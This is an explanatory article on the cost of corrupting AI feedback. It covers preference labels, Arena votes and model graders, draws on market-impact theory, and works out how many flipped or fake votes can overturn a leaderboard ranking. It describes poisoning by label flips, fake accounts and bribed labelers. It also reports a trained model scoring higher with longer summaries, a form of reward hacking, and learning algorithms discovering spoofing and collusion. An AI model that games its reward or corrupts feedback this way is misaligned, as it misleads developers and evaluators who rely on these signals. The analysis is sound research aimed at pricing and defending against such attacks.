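# What it costs to corrupt AI feedback: measuring the manipulation cost of preference labels, crowd ratings and model-graded evaluations

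## What does it mean to put a price on corrupting AI feedback?

Developers of AI language models have no formula for the quality of an answer, so they rely on judgments. Paid workers read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, members of the public vote on comparison websites, and language models grade the output of other language models. A judgment becomes a *feedback signal* when a developer uses it to train or evaluate a system. Anyone who can manipulate these judgments can change the resulting model or evaluation. The *manipulation cost* of a signal is the least an attacker must spend to move it, or a model trained on it, by a stated amount. Finance has a long-established counterpart called market impact, which is how much an order of a given size changes a price. AI feedback has no equally established measure. Researchers have measured parts of the cost, often in units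 other than money.

### From a judgment to the thing it changes

A *preference label* records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge found better. Professional workforces produce these labels for the most popular language models, and developers usually buy them through data vendors. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Labelers often answer on a scale of five or eight steps, which developers commonly reduce to a plain A or B before training. Developers then use the labels to train a *reward model*, which scores answers to guide the language model's training. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore have little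 information for estimating how exposed a particular model is to corrupted labels.

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a public website that collects crowd ratings. Visitors compare the answers of two models and vote for one or declare a tie, and the site uses the votes to rank models on a leaderboard. Ordinary products collect the same kind of feedback. ChatGPT has shown users two completions side by side, and the image generator Midjourney records which of several pictures a user picks. Some companies train on these clicks and others use them only to compare models, but the person clicking usually can't tell which.

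A *model grader* is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models, and its verdicts can serve as a test or as a training signal. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, used a pool of 13 simulated judges to compute a win rate, the share of 805 instructions on which the judges preferred a model's answer to that of a fixed reference model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used a grader's scores from 1 to 10 directly as the training reward in one set-up. They also used a grader to help choose which version of a model to keep. From each training run they shortlisted four versions with high reward, had a language model judge each against the starting model, and read a dozen examples by hand. Corrupting the grader at this stage can change which version is kept without altering any training data.

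*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the standard way to turn preference labels into a trained model. A developer starts with a model already fine-tuned on example answers, samples two answers to each of many prompts, and has people mark the better one. The developer fits a reward model to those labels. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Labelers never see most of the answers that shape the final model. The reward model can extend a corrupted pattern in the labels to prompts the attacker never touched, but a stray bad label can have little effect among thousands of honest ones.

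*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) drops the separate reward model and computes an implicit reward from the language model itself. An answer's implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the model writes the answer, divided by the probability that a frozen reference copy does. Training adjusts the model so that these rewards fit the labels, which makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. A bad label therefore affects the language model directly, and the developer has no separate reward model to inspect.

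### The Bradley–Terry model

RLHF, DPO and leaderboards built on pairwise votes generally rest on one formula. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a score, and the difference between two scores fixes the odds that one beats the other. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

The competitors are answers to the same prompt in a reward model and whole models on a leaderboard. Suppose A's score a is 1.2 and B's score b is 0.5. The gap is 0.7, so the odds in A's favor are exp(0.7), or about 2 to 1, and A should win about 67% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the odds, because they depend only on the gap.

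Fitting the model does the same calculation in reverse. If A has won 67 of 100 votes against B, with no other competitors, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 67/33, or 0.71. Suppose someone then reverses ten of A's wins through *label flips*, which change the label but leave the prompt and answers unchanged. The record becomes 57 to 43, and the gap shrinks to 0.28.

### Rating security by what an attacker must spend

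The idea of measuring a system by what it would cost to attack comes from computer security. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed a measure called the *cost to break*, which is the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a hole in a system. He credited the idea to cryptographers, who had long estimated what an attack would cost an adversary using the cheapest equipment and the best known methods. The measure is appealing because defenders can estimate this cost themselves, just as an attacker would. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief who wants money, provided, as Schechter noted, that the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

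He also proposed a way to measure it. A company offers a reward for each new hole in its own product and repairs the holes people report. Once the reports stop, the reward is a lower bound on the cost to break. This method works poorly for feedback because, while a company can close a hole in its software, a feedback system is supposed to let votes move the score. Money can therefore always buy some influence, and the useful question is how much a given sum buys.

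Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, brought attacker cost into machine learning, with spam filters as their main case. They defined a filter's *minimal adversarial cost* as the lowest cost among all the messages that the filter lets through. Cost meant lost persuasiveness more than money. The spammer starts from an ideal sales pitch, and each change to it has a weight, which is higher for deleting the product's name than for deleting most other words. The attacker does not know how the filter works and has to learn by sending test messages. For filters that add up weighted features, Lowd and Meek proved that a manageable number of tests is enough to get close to the minimum cost, within any chosen margin if the features are continuous, and within a factor of two if the features are yes-or-no and every change has the same weight. Hiding how these filters work therefore protects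 them only a little. Reward models are far more complicated than weighted sums, so the proofs do not transfer to them.

The cost view then faded as researchers found that tiny changes to an image could fool a vision model, and the field came to measure attacks mostly by the mathematical distance between the altered input and the original. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argued for measuring attacks in money again, at least for systems such as fraud detectors. Switching a transaction from an Android phone to an iPhone has a price, even though nobody can say whether it is a "small" change. They gave the attacker a budget and, in a second version, subtracted the cost of an attack from its gain, since getting a $2,000 fraud past the detector can be worth far more than getting a $200 one past it. They also pointed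 out that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, which makes such estimates easier.

### A definition for feedback signals

Feedback needs a definition with one more moving part than the spam filter's, because a score can move a little or a lot. Let x stand for a plan of attack (these flips, those extra votes), c(x) for what the plan costs, and F for the set of plans open to the attacker. Let S(x) be the output after the attack and S(0) the output without it. The output might be a leaderboard score, a win rate, or how often a trained model recommends some product. The manipulation cost of moving it by d is then

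C(d) = the minimum of c(x), over all plans x in F for which S(x) − S(0) ≥ d.

This adapts Lowd and Meek's minimum, with the size of the move added as an input.

In the 67-to-33 record, the cost depends heavily on F. An attacker who can reverse existing votes needs 17 flips to bring A and B level, while one who can only add votes needs 34. An attacker who cannot see the current tally has to plan for a range of possible tallies and will tend to use more votes than necessary, so for that attacker the definition also needs a stated chance of success, say 95%. A cost is hard to compare with others unless it is quoted with the size of the move and the attacker's access and knowledge.

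### Four attackers

Kireev and colleagues describe an attacker in terms of knowledge, access and budget. The same terms separate four kinds of attacker on feedback, though the division into four is not theirs.

An outsider with fake accounts can attack public votes and in-product ratings. This attacker can add judgments but cannot alter anyone else's, and pays mainly for accounts and for getting them past the site's checks. Once an account works, more votes from it are nearly free until somebody notices, so the total cost depends more on the number of accounts than on the number of votes.

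A hired labeler already has access to the feedback process, and the developer pays their wages. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the brokers that place such workers with companies like OpenAI and Meta. Labelers can corrupt only the items assigned to them. Answering wrongly costs them no money up front, but it puts their future income at risk. A third party who wants wrong answers has to find the right workers and compensate them for that risk.

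Some labelers need no bribe to misreport their preferences because they care about the result. Such a *strategic labeler* might hold shares in a company whose model is on the leaderboard, or want a chatbot to share their political views. If a developer reduces ratings on an eight-step scale to a choice between A and B, exaggerating a mild preference has no effect, so the labeler can manipulate the data only by choosing the response they don't prefer.

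The model under training differs from other attackers because it has no budget and need not have any intention. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, regardless of why they score well. Lee and colleagues found that human evaluators preferred the summaries of a model trained on AI feedback to those of the starting model 71% of the time. The trained model's summaries were also longer, averaging 164 characters against 132. After a statistical correction for length, which the researchers call imperfect, the figure fell to 59%, removing more than half of the lead over an even split. Training changed the summaries the evaluators saw, using the developer's computing time, and nobody had to report dishonestly. The amount of training is therefore a more sensible unit for this attacker than a count of bad labels, which measures nothing here.

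### What an honest label costs

The obvious baseline for any dollar figure on corrupting feedback is the ordinary price of a judgment, which was well under a dollar in 2023. Dubois and colleagues paid $6 for 1,000 simulated judgments and put human ones at 50 times as much, or about $0.30 each. Lee and colleagues used a cloud provider's price list to estimate that a human comparison of two summaries cost $0.67, and they estimated $0.06 for one by GPT-4.

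Human work on long answers now costs more. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) describes an annotation project in which a plain choice between two long answers to a difficult query took 419 seconds. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports pay of about $18 an hour for annotators on the crowd-work site Prolific, whose tasks included comparing two responses. Together, these figures imply about $2.10 per label, an estimate that appears in neither paper.

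Using specialists raises the cost considerably. AITraining.jobs's *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) lists a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised pay rates on December 5, 2026. At that rate the same 419 seconds would cost about $5.80, though the median covers every kind of AI training work, not only comparisons. At the top end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour, which would bring the cost to roughly $47.

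Short items remain cheap to label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labeling TikTok comments for hate speech cost $0.083 per human label and $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label. Model labels can cost more, though. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates about $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, assuming a generous amount of text for each.

### Why 1% of the data is not yet a price

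Research on corrupted training data often reports its results as a share of the data. Like the distances that Kireev and colleagues objected to, this unit is convenient for comparing experiments but does not measure cost in money. One percent of the 10,000 human-labeled pairs in *AlpacaFarm* is 100 labels, or $210 at $2.10 each, while one percent of a million pairs is 10,000 labels, or $21,000 at the same price.

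Even those sums are prices for honest labels, and only for the ones buyers keep. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models read the word "they", crowd labels cost $40.98 per 100, or $93.33 per 100 usable labels after the researchers excluded unreliable workers. If an attacker's labels were discarded at the same rate, the attacker would have to submit about 228 to get 100 into the data. Timing probably matters too. Lambert expects buyers to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, so a bad label delivered in week one is less likely to reach the model than one delivered in week five.

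Which labels the attacker corrupts may matter more than how many. Honest labels are already noisy. Dubois and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with one another only 66% of the time. To imitate this, they randomly reversed a quarter of their simulated training labels. They did not add this noise to their evaluations because uniform noise does not change how models rank. An attacker's flips all push in the same direction, so a percentage that would be harmless as random error could be enough to distort the results if every flip favored one product or answer style.

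A corrupt label can cost less than the honest wage. Most of those 419 seconds went into reading a hard query and two long answers, which a labeler who has already decided what to report can skip. A corrupt label may therefore take less work than an honest one, unless the buyer logs the time spent on each item and follows up on the fast ones.

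## How do financial markets measure what it costs to move a price?

Financial economists measure how far a price moves for each share or dollar traded, and how much the person who moved it should expect to lose. The loss can be far smaller than the amount traded, because someone who spends $20,000 pushing up a price still owns what they bought and loses only what they overpaid. Economists have a standard model of that loss and a well-measured law for the size of the price move. They have also run experiments in which they deliberately moved prices to see whether other traders would move them back.

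### Why a large order moves the price

Most exchanges keep an *order book*, a list of *limit orders*, which are standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. A *market order* trades immediately against the best offers in the book. Suppose the book for a stock holds 300 shares for sale at $50.01, 500 at $50.02 and 1,000 at $50.05. A market order for 1,000 shares takes the first two lots and 200 shares of the third. The buyer pays 2.3 cents a share above $50 on average, and the cheapest share still for sale now costs $50.05. A patient buyer could post a limit order instead, but it would join the back of the queue at its price, as the fund manager CFM notes in *Executing with impact* (2022).

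Real order books hold little volume compared with the amounts investors want to trade. In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) found that for the most liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, the volume available at the best price is typically only about one ten-thousandth of a day's volume. Investors therefore split a large order into a series of small ones, typically about ten when the whole order is no more than 1% of the day's volume. The pauses between them give other traders time to refill the book, but a large buy order still raises the price, because sellers ask for more when a run of buying suggests that somebody may know something they don't.

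### Kyle's λ

Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) expressed that suspicion as a formula. His simplest model has one round of trading and three kinds of trader. An insider knows what the stock will be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers fill everyone's orders but see only the net total (purchases minus sales). Competition forces them to set the price at their best estimate of the stock's value given that total.

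Let the value v have a normal distribution with mean p₀ and standard deviation σᵥ. The noise traders' net order u is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. The insider orders x shares, so the market makers see y = x + u. Suppose they set the price by a straight-line rule:

p = p₀ + λy.

The insider's expected profit is then x(v − p₀ − λx), since the noise averages out to zero. The profit is largest at x = (v − p₀) / 2λ, which is half the order that would move the price to v, because each extra share raises the price the insider pays for the whole order.

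The market makers have to choose λ so that the price really is their best estimate. For normal variables, the right slope is the covariance of v and y divided by the variance of y. With the insider's order put in, that gives

λ = (σᵥ² / 2λ) / (σᵥ² / 4λ² + σᵤ²),

which simplifies to

λ = σᵥ / 2σᵤ.

The price impact per share, λ, is half the uncertainty about the stock's value divided by the usual amount of noise trading. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the market's *depth*, the number of shares it takes to move the price by one dollar.

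If a stock's value has a standard deviation of $4 and noise trading has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares, then λ is 4 / 20,000, or $0.0002 per share, and the depth is 5,000 shares per dollar. A manipulator who knows nothing about the stock and wants to raise its price by $1 has to buy 5,000 shares. The purchase doesn't change the stock's expected value, so the manipulator overpays by $1 per share on average, for an expected loss of $5,000.

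A $2 move takes 10,000 shares, each overpriced by $2, for a loss of $20,000. In general, a move of d dollars costs

expected loss = d² / λ,

so the loss grows with the square of the move. Small nudges are very cheap. Moving this stock by ten cents takes 500 shares and costs $50.

If noise trading doubles, λ halves, and the $1 move takes 10,000 shares and costs $10,000. More uninformed trading makes a market more expensive to manipulate because market makers have less reason to read information into any one order. In Kyle's model, it doesn't make prices less accurate, because the insider can hide larger orders in the noise and trades more, which exactly offsets the added noise.

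This assumes that the market makers don't expect a manipulator. If they knew that someone would buy 5,000 shares regardless of value, they would subtract 5,000 from the total and the price wouldn't move. The manipulator can move the price because the market makers think the order might come from an informed trader.

### The square-root law

Kyle's model predicts that twice the order has twice the impact. Measurements on real exchanges show something else. A large order, added up over all its pieces, moves the price by roughly

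impact ≈ Yσ√(Q/V),

where Q is the size of the order, V is the day's trading volume, σ is the stock's daily volatility (the typical size of its price moves in a day), and Y is a constant that is usually a little below one. If σ is 2% and Y is 0.84, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.17%. Doubling that move takes four times the volume.

The best evidence comes from Tokyo, where the exchange gave researchers records that identify the account behind each order. Public data don't identify accounts, and most earlier studies used the private records of particular funds. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) analyzed orders from January 2012 to November 2019. They treated consecutive market orders in the same direction from the same trader as parts of one large order, and measured how much the price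 changed from the start of that order to its end. The exchange reassigned its account numbers in 2015, so they analyzed the periods before and after separately, with 942 liquid stocks in the first and 1,357 in the second.

Sato and Kanazawa estimated the exponent that best fits the curve for each stock. A straight line would give 1 and a square root 0.5. The average was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071 across stocks. To check whether the differences between stocks were real, they simulated markets in which the exponent is exactly 0.5 and analyzed them the same way. The simulations also gave an average of 0.489, with nearly as much spread, so most of the variation in the real data is probably sampling error. They repeated the analysis for 1,293 active traders and got an average of 0.493, with much more scatter. Two rival theories predict that the exponent should change with the distribution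 of order sizes in each stock, but the Tokyo data show no such relationship.

Maitrier and colleagues used the same exchange's records to test whether the price responds to information or simply to volume. They randomly shuffled the traders' identities to create artificial "large orders" from pieces that different people had sent for different reasons. These artificial orders followed the same square-root law as the real ones, so the team concluded that impact is essentially mechanical. That conflicts with Kyle's explanation, in which prices move because orders might carry information, and the dispute isn't settled. It may not matter much to a manipulator, because under either explanation orders are anonymous and an uninformed purchase initially moves the price as much as an informed one.

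*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) supports the same conclusion with weaker data from a single stock, using 178 trading days of Apple's order book. The feed doesn't identify traders, so Vasaikar inferred which trades belonged together and found 1,012 large orders in the first 20 days. The best-fitting exponent was 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.66. This interval excludes a linear relationship, which would have an exponent of 1, but is consistent with many other curves. The inferred orders probably include other people's trades, so Vasaikar reports the constant Y both as fitted (0.69) and halved to correct for this (0.34).

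If the price follows the square-root curve while a manipulator buys, then later falls back to where it started, doubling the move multiplies the manipulator's loss by eight, compared with four under Kyle's formula. Suppose a $50 stock trades 10 million shares a day, with σ and Y as before. The manipulator overpays by an average of two-thirds of the full move per share. To push the price up 0.25%, the manipulator must buy about 221,000 shares, worth $11 million, and loses about $18,000. A 0.5% push takes 886,000 shares, and the loss is about $148,000. None of the three studies makes this calculation, and it depends on the price falling all the way back.

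### What remains after the trading stops

A manipulator who has bought shares to push up the price can sell them at any time, without waiting for the price to fall back. The cost of this round trip depends on how much of the price impact is temporary. Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss's 2000 model, which many brokers still use to schedule large orders, separates the two kinds of impact. *Permanent impact* is a lasting shift in the price, proportional to the number of shares traded. *Temporary impact* is a further worsening of the trader's price that depends on the speed of trading and disappears when the trading stops. Trading more slowly reduces temporary impact but increases the risk that the price will move for unrelated reasons.

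Suppose someone buys Q shares at a steady pace over a time T. Let γ be the permanent impact per share and η the temporary impact per unit of speed. The price ends up γQ higher, and the buyer has paid

½γQ² + ηQ²/T

more than the shares would have cost at the starting price. Selling at the same pace brings in ½γQ² − ηQ²/T more than the starting price. The permanent parts cancel, and the round trip costs 2ηQ²/T. Going half as fast halves the bill. But the price is then back where it began, so the manipulator has in effect rented the higher price for as long as the position stayed open. The rent is low in this model partly because it contains no informed traders to push the price back in the meantime.

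Economists reject models of price impact in which a trader can expect to profit from a round trip. Huberman and Stanzl (2004) proved in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* that if impact is permanent and doesn't change over time, it must be linear in trade size. Any other shape allows a series of trades with unlimited expected profit and negligible risk relative to that profit.

Suppose, for example, that every order permanently moves the price by one cent times the square root of its size. A trader buys 100 shares one at a time, starting from a price of $10.00. Each purchase adds a cent, so the last share costs $11.00 and the total is $1,050.50. The trader then sells all 100 in a single order, which lowers the price by only ten cents, to $10.90. Even if every share sells at that lower price, the sale brings in $1,090, and the trader makes $39.50 while leaving the price 90 cents higher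 than it started. If price impact were proportional to order size, the single sale would exactly reverse the price increase from the 100 purchases.

Price impact in real markets can follow a square-root curve without giving traders a free profit, partly because the impact fades. Huberman and Stanzl's result restricts only the permanent part of the impact, so the temporary part can have other shapes. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, assumed that a round trip should never make money on average and showed that this links the shape of the impact curve to the way impact decays. Exponential decay, a common assumption, is compatible only with a straight line. Maitrier and colleagues found a slower decay in Tokyo, where the impact of a single small order shrinks with the square root of the time since it traded. The square-root law also applies to the whole order, however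 the trader divides it, so splitting a purchase into 100 pieces doesn't multiply its effect as it does in the example.

Timing can create the same problem. Kyle extended his model to continuous trading and found that depth has to stay constant through the day. If depth rose later in the day, a trader could push the price up while the market was shallow and sell at a better average price once it was deep. Designers of a system where influence costs money have to rule out this kind of scheme, or the stated cost of an attack can be negative.

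### Who collects the manipulator's loss

The $5,000 in Kyle's example goes to the people who sold to the manipulator at an inflated price. The prospect of this gain limits the damage by attracting traders who sell until the price comes down. Kyle called the speed of this recovery *resiliency*. In a market that is deep but not resilient, moving the price takes a lot of money, but the change lasts.

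Much of the research on this is about *prediction markets*, where people trade shares that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if some event happens. A price of 62 cents then reads as a 62% chance. Some people trade just to change that number, as politicians have done by betting on themselves to look more likely to win. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, added such a person to a model like Kyle's. The other traders don't know what price the manipulator wants, but they correct for the average target, so only the unpredictable part of the manipulation affects the price. Like noise trading, that part raises the profits of informed traders, so more people become informed, and the average price can end up more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

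Some laboratory evidence supports them. In experimental markets run by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in 2006, other traders expected the manipulators' biased orders and discounted them, which left prices as accurate as before, as summarized in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026). In other laboratory markets, though, well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price destroyed its value as a forecast. The theory holds only if a better-informed trader has enough money to trade against the manipulator.

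Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this in a field experiment on Manifold, a site with thousands of user-created markets that ran on a play currency. Users could convert their winnings into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly pushed the price up by five percentage points, pushed it down by five, or did nothing in each of 817 markets. They excluded any market where the push would have cost more than 200 units ($2).

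The researchers' trades opened a ten-point gap between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60, so other traders had undone less than half of the manipulation in two months. A smaller follow-up in 110 markets, using a currency that users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results over about a week. The researchers moved prices by four points in these markets and spent $15.72 per market on average.

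After a week, markets with an above-median number of traders had undone 33% of the push, against 17% for the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus had undone 47%, against 23% for the others, although this difference is on the edge of statistical significance. Rasooly and Rozzi attribute the slower recovery to traders who have no outside estimate and so treat the price itself as evidence. In their simulations, traders who took all their beliefs from the price never corrected it. I expect their main figures overstate how easily someone could manipulate a major election market, because the average market in the sample had only 27 traders and the cost limit excluded the deepest ones. But a five-point push was small enough to look plausible, so a careful manipulator might choose one of that size.

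Their set-up also shows that a manipulator can spend far more than they expect to lose. On Manifold, people trade against an automatic market maker, a pool of "yes" and "no" shares that sets the price by formula. The simulations start with 1,000 of each, which makes the price 50%. Under that formula, moving the price to 55% takes about 105.5 units of currency, which buys 201 "yes" shares. If the event still has a 50% chance, those shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so the manipulator expects to lose five units.

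Estimates for larger markets need the same correction. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) applied Kyle's idea to 173.7 million trades on Polymarket, where people bet real money. For each type of share, they fitted a straight line between net dollars of buying and the change in price, leaving out periods of unusually large moves. The slope estimates λ, and dividing five percentage points by it gives the dollars that normally accompany a move of that size. The median was $21,773 overall and ranged by category from $6,800 for culture to $110,183 for sports.

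These figures cover only the 43% of shares with a clearly measurable slope. They measure the money traded, which Ibrahim and Zaki point out is more than a manipulator would lose. At a starting price of 50 cents, $21,773 buys about 41,500 shares at an average of 52.5 cents. If the true chance hasn't changed, the buyer has overpaid by 2.5 cents a share, or about $1,040 as a rough estimate. This assumes that the price rises steadily during the buying and that nobody trades to push it back down before the buying ends. A manipulator who had to hold the price up against determined sellers would need to keep buying and would lose more with each purchase.

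A manipulator may also want the moved price to reach the news. To estimate what that would cost, Ibrahim and Zaki divided the cost of a five-point move by the share of large moves that journalists cited within a week. The result was between $0.7 million and $1.0 million at every level of market prominence. Moving the most prominent markets cost about eleven times as much as moving obscure ones, but journalists were also about twelve times as likely to cite them. This figure also counts money traded, so the manipulator's loss would be much smaller.

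A manipulator who also has a bet in another market may not lose any money. Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million on Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts in periods when someone appeared to be pushing the Bitcoin price just before settlement. This pattern largely disappeared once Polymarket began settling the contracts on a 60-second average price.

### Orders that never trade

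Kyle's λ measures how much completed trades move the price, but traders also react to orders still waiting in the book. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) describes how *spoofing* exploits this reaction. A spoofer who wants to buy posts a genuine limit order to buy and a large order to sell on the other side of the book. Other traders see the large sell order, expect the price to drop, and hurry to sell first. Some of them sell to the spoofer, who then cancels the large order.

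The large order changed other people's behavior at almost no cost. Because it never traded, the spoofer holds no overpriced position and no counterparty has profited by correcting the price. A dishonest vote on a leaderboard is similar, since the voter buys nothing that could lose value. A spoofer loses money in the market only if somebody trades against the large order before it is canceled. The expected loss is the probability of such a trade times the loss it would cause, and a fast trader can keep that probability low. Most of the deterrent therefore has to come from outside the market. Spoofing is illegal in the United States, and its cost to the spoofer depends mainly on the risk of detection and the size of the penalty.

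Penalties work less well when nobody intended to manipulate anything. García Arenas modeled a market maker that leaves its decisions to a learning algorithm. The algorithm is designed to make money without holding too much stock, and it can only place and cancel ordinary orders. It can still learn that placing a large order on one side and then canceling it makes its other orders more likely to trade. García Arenas derived the conditions under which this becomes the best strategy and found that they held in Nasdaq data for stocks including Apple, Microsoft and Tesla. The more willing the market maker was to hold stock, the more often the best strategy involved manipulation. When two market makers used learning algorithms, the algorithms could learn to coordinate their manipulation.

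## How far does one extra vote or label move the result?

In a market, Kyle's λ is the price change caused by one more share. The equivalent for a leaderboard is the score change caused by one more vote, which follows directly from the Bradley–Terry formula. For two models of nearly equal strength, this change depends only on how many votes the site has already recorded.

### One vote between two models

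Suppose models A and B have met in n battles, of which A won W and lost L. The best-fitting gap between their scores is

θ = ln(W / L).

One more win for A raises the gap by about 1/W. If the models are nearly equal, W is close to n/2, so

impact of one vote ≈ 2/n.

The depth is the inverse, n/2 votes per unit of score, so erasing a lead of θ takes about nθ/2 added votes. The exact number is W − L, or 34 for the 67-to-33 record. Flipping a vote takes a win from A and gives one to B, so it has twice the effect of adding a vote, and an attacker needs half as many.

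Leaderboards usually publish scores on the Elo scale. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so one point equals ln(10)/400, or about 0.0058 Bradley–Terry units, and a 5-point lead is 0.0288 units. If model A leads model B by 5 points after 10,000 battles between them, A has won about 5,072 and lost about 4,928. Adding 144 votes for B, or flipping 72 votes from A to B, would erase the lead. Each added vote therefore moves the gap by about 0.035 points.

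Larger leads take more extra votes per point. If A and B are level after 10,000 battles, A needs 146 extra votes for a 5-point lead, about 3,900 for a 100-point lead, and 45,000 for a 400-point lead, which requires ten wins for every loss.

### Real leads and lucky ones

If A really is 5 points better than B, its surplus of wins grows as honest votes come in. Erasing the lead takes 144 votes after 10,000 battles, 1,439 after 100,000 and 14,391 after a million, or 1.44% of the total in each case. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) also found, in experiments on Arena data, that the number of manipulated votes needed to lift a model grows roughly in proportion to dataset size. Arena's main text leaderboard, with more than 5 million votes, should therefore be much harder to move than its boards with about 100,000.

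If A and B are instead equally good, each battle is a coin toss, and one model will still be ahead by luck. The difference between wins and losses after n battles has a standard deviation of √n, so reversing a typical lead takes about 100 votes after 10,000 battles (1% of the total) and about 1,000 after a million (0.1%). Between those two points, the typical lead shrinks from 3.5 Elo points to 0.35.

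The 5-point lead over 10,000 battles is only 1.4 times the lead that chance would typically produce between equally good models, so we can't be confident that A is better. Fewer than about 2√n votes, where n is the number of battles, can erase any lead too small to pass a 95% significance test. The number of votes an attacker needs to overtake a rival grows with √n if the two models are equally good, but in proportion to n if the rival is better.

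### Influence functions

A real leaderboard has dozens of models, and a vote between two of them also shifts the scores of the others. Statisticians estimate such effects with an *influence function*. They give each vote a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the result changes as that weight changes. Removing a vote means setting its weight to zero, so this rate estimates the vote's effect without recalculating the leaderboard.

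For Bradley–Terry scores, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, write the effect of adding a vote as

change in scores ≈ r H⁻¹ x.

Here x records which two models met, with +1 for one and −1 for the other. The number r is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the win probability implied by the current scores. The matrix H measures how much information the existing votes carry about each model. With two equal models, r is 1/2 for a win and H is n/4, which gives 2/n again. The formula ignores the small change in H when a vote is added or removed, an error of about one part in n for two equal models.

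Because of the surprise term r, some votes move the scores much more than others. If the scores imply that a leading model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a win has an r of only 0.05 and barely changes them. A loss has an r of −0.95, nearly twice the size of the 0.5 in an even match.

### The few votes that matter most

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, used influence functions to estimate how much a result could change if someone removed the most damaging small share of the data. Testing every possible removal is impractical. There are more than a billion ways to remove 4 points from 400, and testing them all would take over 33 years at one second per analysis. Their method, the *Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation*, calculates an influence score for every data point, sorts the scores, and adds up the most harmful ones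 until the predicted change is large enough. Rerunning the analysis without those points shows whether the prediction was right.

Researchers have tested how much the results of published economics studies change when a few data points are removed. One trial of small loans in Mexico covered about 16,500 households and found a statistically insignificant fall in business profits. Removing one household from the data turned the estimate positive, and removing 15 produced a statistically significant rise.

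Broderick and colleagues also showed that collecting more data does not remove this sensitivity. For two equal models, dropping 1% of the votes, all wins for A, lowers A's lead by 0.02 units, or 3.5 Elo points, whether the site has 10,000 votes or 10 million. Statistical error does shrink with more data, so a small, carefully chosen set of votes can still decide the result when the confidence interval is very narrow.

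Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to leaderboards. To test the top k places, they compared each model in them with each model outside, starting with the closest pairs. For each pair, they found the votes that did most to keep the higher model ahead, removed them and refitted all the scores. The refitting confirms every reversal they report, but the search can miss others, because several votes may have a large effect together even though none stands out alone. The search took under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

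The study covered five AI evaluation platforms and, for comparison, two sports. The table shows how many results had to be dropped to change first place.

| Dataset | Judge | Dropped | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Human | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
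| WebDev Arena | Human | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Human | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Human | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

The top two models in the Chatbot Arena data were preview versions of GPT-4. In the two decisive votes, one of them lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7b, on requests for help with Python packaging and ideas for C++ projects. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it picked the GPT-4 answer both times. The formula gives the most influence to upsets like these.

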